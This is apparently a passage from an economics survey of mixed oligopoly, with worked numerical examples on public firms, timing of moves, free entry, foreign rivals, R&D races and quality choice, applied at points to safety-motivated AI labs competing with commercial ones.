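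Benassi, Chirco and Colombo (2021), in *Efficiency of bilateral delegation in a mixed Cournot duopoly*, found a limit to how far a public firm can pressure its private rival. They let the government choose separate weights, as White had in 2002, while the private owner could pay a manager partly for sales. If both sides had already committed to hiring managers, the government could choose weights that led the private manager to sell until price equaled cost. This outcome was best for society but left the private owner no profit, so an owner who foresaw it would refuse to hire a manager. The government did better by announcing a milder objective that it could not change and that left the owner enough profit to make hiring a manager worthwhile.

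### Moving first

A firm can also influence its rival by acting first. The leader chooses its output knowing that the follower will see it and respond. Cournot's 19th-century model has no leader, and the version that adds one is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The table gives the outcomes in the example with rising costs and one private rival.

| Who moves first | Public output | Private output | Price | Welfare | Private profit |
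|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 20 | 40 | 3,200 | 600 |
| Public firm | 35.7 | 21.4 | 42.9 | 3,214 | 689 |
| Private firm | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 3,281 | 625 |

When the public firm leads, the outcome is the same as with a weight of 0.8 and simultaneous moves. In both cases, the public side chooses its output in advance, anticipating the private firm's response. A government that cannot make its firm move first can therefore get the same result by giving it a different objective. It should not do both, because a public leader already allows for its rival's response. The leader's best weight is 1, and a lower weight would make it cut output too far.

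No objective for the public firm can reproduce the outcome in which the private firm leads. The private firm makes 25 units because it knows that the public firm will then make fewer. If the private firm chose at the same time as a public firm that made 37.5 units, it would make only 20.8. To lead, it must be unable to cut back later, perhaps because it has already made the goods or signed contracts to deliver them.

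Private leadership gives the highest welfare in this example because the private firm produces more and the public firm still sells until price equals its own cost. Total output rises, and the two firms divide it more evenly than under simultaneous moves. Lin and Matsumura (2017) found that under private leadership the government should privatize much less of an equally efficient public firm than under simultaneous moves. In this example, the best weight on welfare rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.

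### Who would choose to lead

Most models of mixed oligopoly assume an order of moves. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) proposed a way to let the firms choose it, which Capuano and De Feo (2009) describe in *On Public Inefficiencies in a Mixed Duopoly*. Each firm first decides whether to produce early or late, and then sees the other's decision. If they choose different times, the early firm leads, and if they choose the same time, they produce simultaneously.

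Two profit maximizers that compete in quantities both choose to produce early, because neither wants to be the follower. If both owners of the springs sought profit, a leader would sell 45,000 bottles and the follower would cut back to 22,500. The follower would earn about $5,060 a day, compared with $9,000 when they move together.

Debashis Pal showed in 1998 that when a welfare-maximizing public firm and a private firm can choose when to act, moving simultaneously is never an equilibrium. Amir and De Feo (2014), in *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly*, proved this result for a much wider range of demand and cost conditions. Whichever firm leads, welfare and private profit are both higher than if the firms moved simultaneously.

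The public firm gains when its rival produces more, so it benefits from following a private leader, which expands its output. When the public firm leads, it cuts back to make room for its rival, which benefits the private firm. Both firms would therefore rather follow than move at the same time.

The government and the private firm may still disagree about who should lead. In the example with rising costs, the government prefers the private firm to lead (3,281 against 3,214), while the private firm earns more if the public firm leads (689 against 625). If each waits for the other, they end up moving together, which is worse for both. Kiyono and Tomaru's *Endogenous Timing in Mixed Duopoly with Increasing Marginal Costs* showed that with such costs, either firm may prefer to lead or to follow.

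Capuano and De Feo settle such cases with a rule called risk dominance, which favors the equilibrium that is safer when each firm is unsure what the other will do. For each equilibrium, the rule multiplies the losses the two firms would take by departing from it, and it picks the equilibrium with the larger product. In the example, the government loses 81 and the private firm 25 by departing from private leadership, which gives a product of about 2,030. For public leadership, the losses are 14 and 89 and the product is about 1,270, so the rule picks private leadership. Capuano and De Feo got the same answer in their model wherever both orders were possible.

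With constant costs, a public firm can hold down the price without selling anything if the private firm moves first. Suppose each bottle costs the public owner 20 cents and the private owner 10. If the private owner moves first, its best plan is to sell 80,000 bottles at 20 cents, just enough to leave the public owner no reason to sell any. Welfare is then $40,000 a day, compared with an ideal of $40,500 and with $33,000 if both owners move at once. The private owner makes $8,000 instead of the $1,000 it would make with simultaneous moves. The public spring sells nothing, but closing it would let the private owner charge much more.

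The threat works only if the private owner expects the public owner to carry it out. Beato and Mas-Colell argued in 1984 that welfare can be higher with the public firm as a follower. They assumed that the public firm commits to a pricing rule and that the private firm takes the rule as given. Amir and De Feo call it tenuous to claim that a public follower's dominant position lets it impose this order of moves by itself. In the timing game, the private firm must also choose to move early.

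Timing matters less in some other markets. Tasnádi and Balogh (2012), in *Does timing of decisions in a mixed duopoly matter?*, studied firms that set prices and found that the order of moves doesn't affect what either firm gains in the most plausible equilibrium.

The order of moves also depends on whether the public firm wants its rival to produce more. In the earlier case, where each private unit does 30 of harm, a public leader would expand to make the private firm cut back, so the private firm would lose by following. A private leader would still expand, which the government would now dislike. Both firms would therefore move early, and so simultaneously, as two profit maximizers do. Pal's result therefore may not apply to a lab that thinks its rivals are building something dangerous. But if labs speed up in response to one another, a leader that wants its rival to slow down will go slower.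 The follower then gains too, so the labs again have a reason to move one after the other.

### When the public firm needs the money

Capuano and De Feo argue that a dollar of public profit is worth more than any other dollar, because it lets the government tax less. The models so far value the two equally. If raising a dollar in taxes costs society an extra λ dollars, a dollar of public profit is worth 1 + λ dollars. A government that takes this into account behaves as if it put a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on welfare and the rest on the firm's profit. If λ is 0.25, the weight on welfare is 0.8.

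The weight here reflects what the government actually wants, so nobody has to commit to it. A lab could have a similar preference without any government involvement. If it funds safety research from its sales and values a dollar of its own profit at $1.25, it will also act like a firm with a welfare weight of 0.8.

A large enough λ undoes the result about timing. Every unit the private firm sells lowers the price the public firm gets, and the lost revenue matters more when λ is higher. At the springs, if the public owner's bottles cost 10 cents more, either firm can move first as long as λ is below about 0.65. Between 0.65 and 0.83, the private firm moves first, and above 0.83 the firms move simultaneously. If the public owner's bottles cost only 2 cents more, those limits drop to about 0.19 and 0.23, so fairly ordinary tax damage would restore simultaneous moves.

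Capuano and De Feo still favor a public firm over one that maximizes profit. In their model, which has one private rival, telling the public firm to maximize profit never raises welfare unless it also makes the firm more efficient. If both firms maximized profit, they would move simultaneously and lose the benefit of having a leader.

Privatization may not be worthwhile even if it makes a firm more efficient. Under simultaneous moves, a public spring that a private owner could run at 10 cents a bottle was worth keeping public only if its extra cost was below about 5.5 cents. If the private rival moves first and taxes do no damage, the limit rises to 30 cents, because the threat of public sales keeps the price below the 40 cents that two efficient profit-seeking owners would charge. With λ at 0.2, the limit is about 23 cents. These higher limits apply only if the private rival commits to selling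 first.

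## Models of entry and of foreign rivals

The results so far assume a fixed number of firms. Over time, profits attract new firms and losses drive others out, so a public firm can affect how many rivals it has as well as how much each one produces. A market has free entry when any firm that expects to cover its costs can start up. Firms then keep entering until the next one would lose money.

### Why too many firms may enter

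Mankiw and Whinston's *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) explained why free entry can bring in too many firms. If existing firms cut their output when a newcomer arrives, part of the newcomer's revenue comes from customers it has taken from them. The newcomer counts all of that revenue as a gain, but society gains much less. Mankiw and Whinston called this the business-stealing effect.

In the rising-cost example with a = 100 and k = 1, suppose each firm also pays a fixed cost of 150. If seven firms all maximize profit, each makes 11.1 units, sells them at about 22 and earns a profit of 35. An eighth firm can enter and just break even, making 10 units and selling them at 20. But the other seven cut back to 10 units each, so total output rises only from 77.8 to 80. The extra units are worth about 47 to buyers, and the seven firms save about 82 in production costs. The eighth firm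 spends 200, so welfare falls by 71.

Welfare would be highest with five firms, at 3,332, compared with 3,200 under free entry. The price would be about 29 instead of 20, so buyers would lose 649, while the firms would gain 781.

Entry is not always excessive. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, a study of American stations, notes that lower prices or wider choice can offset the business-stealing effect. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) shows that too few firms enter if existing ones respond to a newcomer by producing more. *Free Entry into a Co-opetitive Mixed Oligopoly* (Yoshikawa, 2019) finds that entry can be too low or too high when firms' investments also raise demand for their rivals' products.

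### Free entry alongside a public firm

Now suppose that one firm in the example is public, with a welfare weight of 1. A private firm still chooses its output so that p = 2q₁, which makes its profit

pq₁ − q₁²/2 − 150 = 1.5q₁² − 150

Private firms enter until their profit is zero, which happens when q₁ = 10 and the price is 20. Neither depends on the public firm's output. Buyers want 80 units at that price, and private firms supply whatever the public firm does not.

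The public firm makes 20 units, at which point its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. This crowds out private firms by making them exit, leaving six where an all-private market would have eight. The price is 20 and private firms break even in both markets, so the whole welfare gain is the public firm's profit of 50. The gain comes from one firm making 20 units that two would otherwise have made, which saves a fixed cost of 150 but adds 100 to production costs.

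Here, each remaining private firm behaves exactly as it would without the public firm, so the public firm does not discipline its rivals. In *An Analysis of Entry-then-Privatization Model*, Lee, Matsumura and Sato (2017) proved that, under a wide range of demand and cost conditions, the public firm's welfare weight affects neither the price nor each private firm's output.

With the price fixed at 20, welfare is 3,200 plus the public firm's profit, so welfare is highest when that profit is highest. The profit is 20q₀ − q₀²/2 − 150, which peaks at q₀ = 20, the output of a firm with a weight of 1. A profit maximizer in its place would make only 10 units to keep the price up, but new firms would enter and supply the difference, leaving the price at 20 and its profit at zero.

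*Mixed Oligopoly at Free Entry Markets* (Matsumura and Kanda, 2005) shows that full welfare maximization by the public firm is always best in a mixed market with free entry by private firms. It also shows that having a public firm is better than having none only if that firm at least breaks even. In the example, the public firm's fixed cost could rise to 200 before the market would be better off without it.

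Free entry thus reverses De Fraja and Delbono's conclusion that a public firm with many rivals should act like a profit maximizer. If the public firm in the example did so, welfare would at first rise from 3,250 to 3,271. But each of the seven firms would then earn 35, so an eighth would enter and welfare would fall to 3,200.

A lab that hopes to slow an industry by holding back would do worse under free entry than against a single rival, because newcomers replace all of the output it cuts, while the single rival replaced only a third. A lab that expands displaces other firms' output unit for unit, which helps if its own products are safer. Suppose again that each unit of private output does 30 of harm to outsiders and the public firm's output does none. The best public output is then 50, which leaves room for only three private firms. The public firm loses 400 instead of earning 50, but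 it prevents a further 900 of harm, so running the firm at a loss is worthwhile.

Free entry poorly describes the market for the most advanced AI models, because building them takes enormous computing power. It better describes the market for products built on other companies' models.

### License fees and subsidies

A government can also limit entry directly by charging firms for a license. Cato and Matsumura (2012), in *Long-Run Effects of Tax Policies in a Mixed Market*, showed that too many firms still enter when one firm is public, but the best license fee is generally lower because the public firm weakens business stealing. In the example, welfare with a public firm would peak at 3,313 with four private rivals, and a fee of 50 would keep out the fifth. Without a public firm, welfare would peak at 3,332 with five firms, and limiting entry to five would take a fee of about 100. A government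 that can set the right fee therefore does slightly better here without a public firm.

Subsidies work less well when firms can enter freely than when the number of firms is fixed. In the example, a per-unit subsidy would attract more private firms without making any of them produce more, and the best subsidy is zero. The public firm keeps its advantage of 50, so the privatization neutrality theorem, under which the right subsidy makes ownership irrelevant, no longer holds. Cato and Matsumura show that the theorem holds again if the government combines a subsidy with a license fee.

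### When firms enter before the state chooses its stake

Matsumura and Kanda's result holds only if the government sets the public firm's weight before private firms decide whether to enter. Lee and colleagues point out that the order is often reversed. Japan began to loosen limits on entry into banking and life insurance in the 1970s but did not start to privatize Japan Post, which had a large stake in both industries, until 2015.

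Once private firms have entered, the best weight is below 1, as it is in any market with a fixed number of firms. The government is then tempted to sell shares so that the public firm will produce less and its rivals can produce more. Private firms that foresee this are more willing to enter. In the example, about 6.8 private firms enter (the models allow fractions), the government chooses a weight of 0.37, and the public firm makes 12.3 units. The price is still 20, but the public firm's profit and the welfare gain both fall from 50 to 20. A safety-motivated lab that others expect to become more commercial could encourage entry in the same way.

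A government can try to commit itself by law to keeping a stake in a firm. Japan's government must keep more than a third of the shares in NTT, the former telephone monopoly. But such a law can change. The government had to hold two thirds of Japan Tobacco until 2012, when the requirement fell to one third.

The outcome is more extreme if unit costs are constant and the public firm's are higher. According to *Hidden Protectionism by State Enterprises* (2020), a set of lecture slides, each new private firm then leads the government to privatize further, which raises every private firm's profit and attracts more entrants. The market ends up with either no private firms or a fully privatized public firm. *Multiple Long-Run Equilibria in a Free-Entry Mixed Oligopoly* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2018) analyzes how a market with constant costs can settle into more than one long-run outcome.

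The assumption that a fraction of a firm can enter affects the results when a market has few sellers. In the example, a seventh private firm would lose money at any weight above zero. If only whole firms can enter, there will be six private firms whatever positive weight the government chooses, so it can choose 0.4, the best weight for six rivals, and raise welfare to 3,274. The case for a weight of 1 is strongest when each entrant is small compared with the market. The models with a fixed number of firms may be a better guide to an industry with a handful of large AI labs.

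### Foreign rivals

A state-owned firm usually answers to one country, whose welfare consists of buyers' gains and the profits of domestic firms. If its private rivals are foreign-owned, their profits do not count towards that welfare. Lee, Matsumura and Sato trace the study of this case to Corneo and Jeanne (1994) and Fjell and Pal (1996). In *A Mixed Oligopoly in the Presence of Foreign Private Firms*, Fjell and Pal found that the price is lower with foreign rivals than when all the private firms are domestic.

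In the example with one private rival and fixed costs left out, the public firm makes 40 units, a domestic rival makes 20 and the price is 40. If the rival is foreign, the public firm makes 50 units, the rival makes 16.7 and the price is 33.3.

The public firm now sells below its marginal cost. Its last unit costs 50 to make and sells for 33.3, a loss of 16.7. But if the foreign firm's output stays the same, another unit from the public firm lowers the price by 1, which saves buyers 16.7 on the 16.7 units they get from the foreign firm. That saving equals the loss. The lower price on the public firm's own units only moves money within the country, from the firm to its customers.

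The public firm raises national welfare from 2,600 to 2,639 by making 50 units instead of 40. The foreign owner's profit falls from 600 to 417, so the country and the foreign owner together are 144 worse off.

*Public Stackelberg leadership in a mixed oligopoly with foreign firms* (2001) shows that a public firm always produces less when it moves first than under simultaneous moves, because it allows for its rival's response. In the example, it makes 47.1 units and national welfare rises to 2,647. The government could get the same result under simultaneous moves by giving the firm a weight of 0.91 on national welfare. When the rival was domestic, the best weight was 0.8, so with a fixed number of firms, foreign competition is a reason to give the public firm a higher weight on welfare.

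The case for privatization also depends on the order in which firms move. Pal and White argued in 1998 that if the government subsidizes output optimally and a foreign firm competes in the market, privatization always raises national welfare. Sepahvand (2002), in *Privatisation in a Regulated Market, Open to Foreign Competition*, attributes this result to their assumption that all firms move at once. If the public firm moves first, national welfare can be as high as it would be under privatization.

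### Free entry by foreign firms

With free entry, the aggressive strategy can leave the country worse off. If the fixed cost of 150 applies again and foreign firms enter until they make no profit, the price is again 20 and the country has no foreign profits to capture. A public firm that puts full weight on national welfare still makes 50 units, because in this example that is its best response to any number of foreign rivals. Only three foreign firms can then survive.

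Buyers gain nothing, since the price would be 20 even without the public firm. The public firm expands to lower the price, but foreign firms leave until the price is back at 20. The public firm loses 400, which reduces national welfare to 2,800. If it closed, eight foreign firms would serve the market and national welfare would be 3,200.

The country would do best if the public firm made 20 units, as it did with domestic rivals. With a weight of θ on national welfare, the firm stops when

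p + θQ = 2q₀

Since the price is 20 and total output is 80, the firm makes 20 units if θ is 0.25. *Long-Run Effects of Foreign Penetration on Privatization Policies* (Cato and Matsumura, 2012) finds that under free entry a government should privatize more as the presence of foreign firms grows, even though this reduces welfare in the short run. *Privatization and entries of foreign enterprises in a differentiated industry* finds a similar contrast between the short and long run in a market where firms sell different varieties.

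The order of decisions also matters here. The table shows the free-entry example when the government chooses the best weight either before or after private firms enter.

| Private firms' owners | Government sets weight | Weight | Private firms | Public output | Public profit | National welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Before entry | 1 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 3,250 |
| Domestic | After entry | 0.37 | 6.8 | 12.3 | 20 | 3,220 |
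| Foreign | Before entry | 0.25 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 3,250 |
| Foreign | After entry | 0.60 | 4.6 | 33.9 | −47 | 3,153 |

Once foreign firms have paid to enter, the government is tempted to make its own firm more aggressive to take some of their profit. Foreign firms expect this, so fewer of them enter, and the country is worse off than if it had no public firm. Lee, Matsumura and Xu found in *Ex-ante versus ex-post privatization policies* that choosing the weight before entry is better for any level of foreign ownership except one third, where the order makes no difference.

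Lee, Matsumura and Sato think that governments can more easily resist the temptation to change their shareholding after an early sale when rivals are foreign. With foreign rivals, the temptation is to make the firm too aggressive, which would require buying back shares. That is politically difficult, so an early sale is a credible commitment. With domestic rivals, the temptation is to sell more shares, which is easy.

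### Whose welfare counts

In the example with one rival, a firm that counts only its own profit makes 25 units, one that counts everyone's gains makes 40, and one that counts everyone's except its rival's makes 50. A firm may therefore compete harder because it cares more about welfare or because it counts fewer people's welfare. The excluded rival need not be foreign. A safety-motivated lab that valued its users' gains as much as its own profit, but gave no weight to its competitors' profits, would also sell below marginal cost. A national AI project could have the same motive when competing with foreign labs, and might also ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to other countries.

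A national objective can also make a firm compete less. *Privatization in an International Mixed Oligopoly* (Chirco and Scrimitore, 2023) models two countries that share a market in which firms compete on price. Each country has a public firm that counts only its own country's welfare. The public firm in the country with more private firms sets a higher price than the other public firm, because a low price would take profits from the private firms in its own country. If the products are similar enough and the difference in the number of private firms is large enough, it charges more than the private firms. Its government may then keep it public to shield domestic firms from competition, whereas an authority that counted both countries' welfare would privatize at least one public firm.

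## Models of research races: when a public laboratory slows the race and when it speeds it up

Every extra unit sold in the models of output and entry is worth something to a buyer, but a second success in a race to make the same discovery is worth nothing. Two labs can therefore easily do more research than the discovery justifies. They can also do too little if others can copy the result.

### Racing and copying

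*Public regulation of R&D racings* (Bontems and Vercammen, 2006) models a race between a public and a private lab in agricultural biotechnology. The paper is an unfinished conference draft, but its algebra is simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose two labs are trying to invent the same thing. Each chooses its chance of success, x, and pays 50x² million dollars, so doubling the chance quadruples the cost. If both succeed, a coin flip decides who gets the patent. The patent is worth $80 million to its owner, which is also the invention's total value to society.

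If the rival's chance of success is y, a private lab expects to make 80x(1 − y/2) − 50x² million dollars. It loses the patent only if the rival also succeeds and wins the coin flip, which is why y is halved. Its best response is

x = 0.8(1 − y/2)

Two private labs each choose a success probability of 0.57, but society would do best if each chose 0.44. When both labs succeed, society has paid twice for one invention. Each lab still has an even chance of getting the patent, so it counts half of these duplicate successes as a gain. This resembles the business-stealing effect in models of entry.

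Now suppose other companies can build on the invention without paying. The patent is worth only $40 million, while society still gains $80 million. Each private lab now chooses 0.33, which is too low. The race still pushes the labs to do more, but the benefits they cannot capture reduce their effort by a larger amount. If society gained only $50 million, the two effects would cancel out and the private labs would choose the right effort.

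### Adding a public lab

A public lab counts society's whole gain and both labs' costs, and it does not mind who gets the patent. Its own success is useful only if the rival fails, so its best response is

x = 0.8(1 − y)

This holds whether the patent is worth $80 million or $40 million, because society gains $80 million either way. The table compares the outcomes.

| Value of patent ($ million) | Labs | Chance each lab chooses | Chance that either succeeds | Welfare ($ million) |
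|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Two private | 0.57 each | 0.82 | 32.7 |
| 80 | Public and private | 0.24 public, 0.71 private | 0.78 | 34.3 |
| 40 | Two private | 0.33 each | 0.56 | 33.3 |
| 40 | Public and private | 0.57 public, 0.29 private | 0.69 | 35.1 |
| Either | Best for society | 0.44 each | 0.69 | 35.6 |

When the patent is worth $80 million, the public lab slows the race, which saves $5.0 million in research costs but gives up $3.3 million in expected benefits. When the patent is worth $40 million, the public lab speeds the race up, adding $11.1 million in expected benefits and $9.3 million in costs. In both cases, the public lab brings the chance of an invention closer to the best level.

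The private lab changes its effort in the opposite direction from the public lab each time, because the labs' efforts are strategic substitutes. When the public lab holds back, the private lab faces less competition for the patent, so it spends $24.9 million instead of $16.3 million. Its chance of owning the invention rises from 41 percent to 62 percent. A safety-motivated lab that held back in a race like this would slow the field overall but make a commercial rival faster and more likely to win.

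The two labs also divide the work badly. With the $40 million patent, the chance of success is almost exactly right, but welfare is about $0.5 million below its maximum because the public lab does most of the research, and extra effort costs more there than it would at the private lab.

A tax or subsidy would avoid this waste. If the government taxed 29 percent of the $80 million patent's value, two private labs would each choose 0.44. For the $40 million patent, a 43 percent subsidy would do the same. Under either policy, replacing one private lab with a public one would change nothing, much as in the privatization neutrality theorem.

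### Races in which both labs slow down

Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, also studied a winner-take-all race without copying, but found that the private lab slows down too. With one public and one private lab, each does less research than it would in a race between two private labs, so the invention arrives later on average. Welfare is nevertheless higher.

The difference comes from when the labs pay for their research. In Bontems and Vercammen's model, each lab pays in advance and gets one chance to succeed. *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D* (Naseem, 2002) sets out a model based on Delbono and Denicolò's, in which both labs choose their effort at the same time and then keep paying until one succeeds.

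A lab's speed here is the average number of inventions it would make per year. A lab working alone at a speed of 0.5 would take two years on average to make one. Suppose a lab with speed s pays 100s² million dollars a year until someone wins a $100 million prize, and the interest rate is 10 percent.

When both labs are private, each chooses a speed of 0.36, and the average wait for the invention is 1.4 years. If one lab is public, it chooses 0.20 and the private lab chooses 0.32, which lengthens the average wait to 1.9 years but raises welfare from $56.2 million to $60.8 million. Welfare is highest, at $64.2 million, when both labs choose 0.18 and the average wait is 2.8 years.

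A private lab decides how fast to go by comparing the prize with what it expects to make if the race continues. It expects to make $28.1 million by continuing against another private lab, so winning now would leave it $71.9 million better off. It expects to make $35.3 million by continuing against the slower public lab, because it is less likely to lose. Winning now would then add only $64.7 million, so the private lab has less reason to hurry.

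The private lab therefore speeds up when the public lab does, which makes its speed a strategic complement to the public lab's. If the private lab is the faster of the two, the public lab also speeds up in response, because it wants to end an expensive race sooner.

A similar split appears in models of purely private races. Naseem describes a 1979 model by Loury in which firms pay a lump sum at the start, and each firm does less research when more firms join. In 1980, Lee and Wilde replaced the lump sum with a running cost and found that each firm does more research when more firms join.

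AI labs have both kinds of cost. A company commits much of the money for a data center before it knows what its next models will achieve, but it pays its researchers monthly. We therefore cannot tell from these models whether a commercial AI lab would speed up or slow down in response to a more cautious one.

The answer also affects how much effort a public lab should commit to if it can choose before its rival. With the $80 million patent and costs paid in advance, it should raise its chance of success from 0.24 to 0.31, because this makes the private lab cut back. In the race with running costs, it should lower its speed from 0.20 to about 0.16, because the private lab will then slow down as well. The gain is small in both cases, at most $0.2 million in the first and about $0.2 million in the second.

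### Easy imitation

When rivals can easily copy an invention, each lab is tempted to wait for the other to make it. Poyago-Theotoky (1998), in *Research-and-Development Competition in a Mixed Duopoly under Uncertainty and Easy Imitation*, found that a public lab can help in this case because it does more research than the private lab. The private lab does less than it would against another private lab. The public lab does more research than would be best for society, and the private lab does less.

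The race with running costs gives the same pattern if each lab gets half the $100 million prize no matter who wins. Two private labs each choose a speed of only 0.10, and the average wait is five years. If a public lab replaces one of them, it chooses 0.19, the private lab chooses 0.08, and the average wait falls to 3.7 years. The public lab exceeds the ideal speed of 0.18 to make up for the private lab's low speed.

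Welfare rises only from $60.0 million to $61.2 million in this example, and it can fall in other cases. Poyago-Theotoky's 1998 paper found no general ranking of the two markets. In an example with quadratic research costs, the better market depended on the size of the innovation. According to Naseem, the public lab raises welfare when the prize is small and lowers it when the prize is large.

Copying reverses the private lab's response to a faster public lab, even though the labs still pay for research as they go. Without copying, the private lab sped up because the public lab threatened to take the prize, but now it slows down because it benefits from the public lab's success and can leave the work to it.

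### When the public lab cares who wins

So far, the public lab has been indifferent between winning and losing. Bontems and Vercammen also consider a case in which a private winner would charge a monopoly price, while a public winner would supply the invention at a competitive price. Society then gains more if the public lab wins, so the public lab has a reason to race.

In the earlier race for the $80 million patent, if society gains $80 million when the private lab wins and $100 million when the public lab wins, the public lab chooses a chance of success of 0.44 instead of 0.24. If its victory is worth $112 million to society, it chooses 0.57, the same as a profit maximizer would. If its victory is worth more than $112 million, an invention is more likely than it would be with two private labs.

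A safety-motivated lab may reason in a similar way if it thinks the world would be safer with its own technology in the lead. In this example, it only needs to value its own victory 40 percent more than its rival's to behave like a commercial lab. If it is wrong and the two victories are equally valuable, welfare falls back to $32.7 million, the same as with two private labs.

The possibility of monopoly pricing also weakens the case for relying on research taxes and subsidies, which can correct how much the labs spend but not the price a private winner charges. A public lab can help with both problems, although it and its rival still divide the research unevenly.

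### Research that lowers costs

Much research has no single winner. Two manufacturers can both find ways to make a product more cheaply, and each may learn from the other. Gil Moltó, Poyago-Theotoky and Zikos, in *Public Policy towards R&D in a Mixed Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied two firms that first invest in lowering their costs and then compete in quantities. A firm that cuts its own unit cost by x also cuts its rival's by βx, where the spillover β runs from 0 to 1.

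Suppose the firms sell the same good and the first buyer would pay 100 more than the first unit costs to make. Each additional unit sold lowers the price by 1, and each unit a firm makes raises the cost of its next one by 2. Cutting unit costs by x requires research that costs x². Without subsidies, their formulas give these cost reductions from each firm's own research:

| Spillover | Two private firms | Public firm | Its private rival |
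|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 11.9 each | 15.0 | 10.8 |
| Complete (β = 1) | 9.5 each | 35.3 | 9.6 |

The public firm does more research because it counts the benefits to buyers and to its rival. Without spillovers, it crowds out some private research, because its lower costs let it take sales from the private firm, which then has fewer units on which to save money. With complete spillovers, the public firm's research also lowers the private firm's costs. The private firm then expects to make more units, so it has slightly more reason to do its own research.

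Gil Moltó and colleagues found that the public firm's research changes from a substitute for its rival's research to a complement once spillovers exceed 0.17. The private firm's research does so above 0.33. Between those levels, the public firm responds to more private research by increasing its own, but the private firm responds to more public research by reducing its own.

They also let the government choose the best research subsidy. Total research and welfare were still higher with a public firm, whatever the level of spillovers. The best subsidy was also larger with a public firm, because total research was still below the social optimum and extra research brought society a higher return than it did without one. Without spillovers, the public firm raised welfare by about 2 percent.

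The result depends on having only one private rival. According to Poyago-Theotoky's survey, a 2020 extension of the model to several private firms found that privatization raises welfare when there are enough of them. De Fraja and Delbono reached the same conclusion in their 1989 model, which did not include research.

Economists also disagree about which kind of firm is more innovative. The survey describes a 1994 model by Nett in which the public firm maximizes output and must break even. The private firm invests more in lowering its costs because it needs an advantage over such an aggressive seller. In 2015, Zhang and Zhong added strong spillovers and found that the public firm invests more.

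Private competition does not necessarily make a public firm more innovative. *Mixed oligopoly, productive efficiency, and spillover* compares a public firm that faces private rivals with a public monopoly. The firm with rivals never invests more in lowering its costs than the monopoly does, and the two invest the same amount if research is equally effective at every firm.

### Choosing a project

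In Ishibashi and Matsumura's *R&D competition between public and private sectors* (2006), a public research institute and a private firm each choose how large an innovation to pursue and how much to spend on it. According to Poyago-Theotoky's survey, the institute aims for too small an innovation and spends too much on it. Ishibashi and Matsumura still argue against privatizing it. A public lab can therefore spend heavily on a modest goal, so its budget is a poor measure of how much it contributes.

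Projects also differ in risk. In the cost-cutting example without spillovers, suppose a firm can choose between a certain cost reduction of 10 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 20. If its rival's costs stay the same, the gamble is better for either firm. A firm with lower costs makes more units and saves money on each, so a reduction of 20 is worth more than twice as much as one of 10.

Compared with the certain reduction, the gamble raises the private firm's expected profit by 14.9 and welfare by 17.4. Welfare rises more because buyers also gain more from a large success than they lose from a failure. The private firm therefore has too little reason to take risks. If the public firm takes the same gamble, welfare rises by 18.6, so the public firm will accept some risky projects that the private firm would reject.

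Competition in prices can reverse this. In the earlier example of two similar products, a unit of the rival's output lowered a product's price half as much as a unit of the firm's own output. If the products are closer substitutes and this ratio is above about 0.62, the private firm gains more from a gamble than society does, because a success lets it take many customers from the public firm and it counts their business as a gain. Above about 0.71, the private firm is also more willing to gamble than the public firm.

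At worst, these gambles fail to lower costs. A public lab would have much less reason to take risks if a failed project could harm people outside the industry.

### Sharing results

In most of these models, the technology determines how much copying and spillover occurs, but a lab can also choose to publish its results. *Disclosure of R&D knowledge in a mixed duopoly* (2020) lets each firm decide how much of its research to disclose. When the firms choose their research separately, the public firm discloses everything and the private firm nothing. The result is the same if the private firm is foreign-owned.

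The cost-cutting example shows why. Without spillovers, the public firm cuts its unit costs by 15.0 and the private firm by 10.8. If the public firm gives its method to its rival and the two methods can be combined, welfare before research costs rises from about 3,116 to 3,532. If the private firm gives its method away instead, its profit before research costs falls from about 781 to 706, because it faces a stronger competitor.

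If a public lab shares its results completely, a private lab in the race may slow down and wait to copy them. Naseem assumes that the private lab gets the whole prize if it wins and can capture some share of it by copying if the public lab wins. When the public lab speeds up, the private lab speeds up too if that share is small, but slows down and waits if it is large. The switch comes at a share of about 89 percent in Naseem's numerical example and about 54 percent in the race with running costs described earlier.

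An intermediate level of sharing can be ideal. In the race with running costs, both labs choose the best speed of 0.18 if the private lab can capture about 82 percent of the prize by copying. The private lab goes too fast with less sharing, because it fears losing, and relies too heavily on the public lab with more. The public lab could in principle achieve this ideal level through its licensing terms, without a tax or a subsidy, but it would need to know the size of the prize and its rival's costs.

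Copying may also require expertise. Naseem considers a private lab that must do its own research to understand and use the public lab's invention. Under some further assumptions, easier copying leads both labs to do more research, because the private lab needs skilled researchers even if it loses the race.

The timing of disclosure also matters. In another version of Naseem's model, the public lab's work lowers the private lab's research costs during the race, which makes the private lab speed up. A lab that wanted a slower race would therefore have reason to withhold such work until the race ended. It might still publish its safety methods immediately if they made rivals' products less dangerous without helping rivals build more powerful ones.

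## Models of quality and pollution, read as models of safety spending

A lab can also spend money on making its products safer. Economists modeling mixed oligopoly have studied two similar kinds of spending, though usually without AI in mind. One is spending to improve quality, which buyers enjoy and pay for, and the other is spending to reduce pollution, which can harm people who bought nothing.

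### How profit maximizers distort quality

Products are vertically differentiated when all buyers prefer higher quality but differ in how much they will pay for it. In the usual model, a buyer with taste v who pays p for a product of quality q gains vq − p.

Suppose that buyers' tastes for quality are spread evenly between 10 and 20, that the product is useful enough for everyone to buy one, and that a unit of quality q costs q²/2 to make. For a buyer with taste v, a slight increase in quality is worth v per unit of improvement and costs q, so the buyer's ideal quality is v. If there are only two products, the best qualities are 12.5 for buyers with tastes below 15 and 17.5 for the rest, which are the average tastes of the two groups.

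Two profit maximizers instead choose qualities of 7.5 and 22.5, one lower than the least demanding buyer wants and the other higher than the most demanding buyer wants. They make their products so different because similar products would force them to compete harder on price. Each can then charge 75 more than its cost, but the poor match between products and buyers lowers welfare by 12.5 per buyer.

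### What a public firm changes

*Mixed Duopoly under Vertical Differenciation* (Grilo, 1994) proved that a public firm can bring about the socially best qualities. If the low-quality firm in the example becomes public, the two firms choose qualities of 12.5 and 17.5. The cheaper product still costs about 103 but is much better, and the price of the other falls from 328 to 178.

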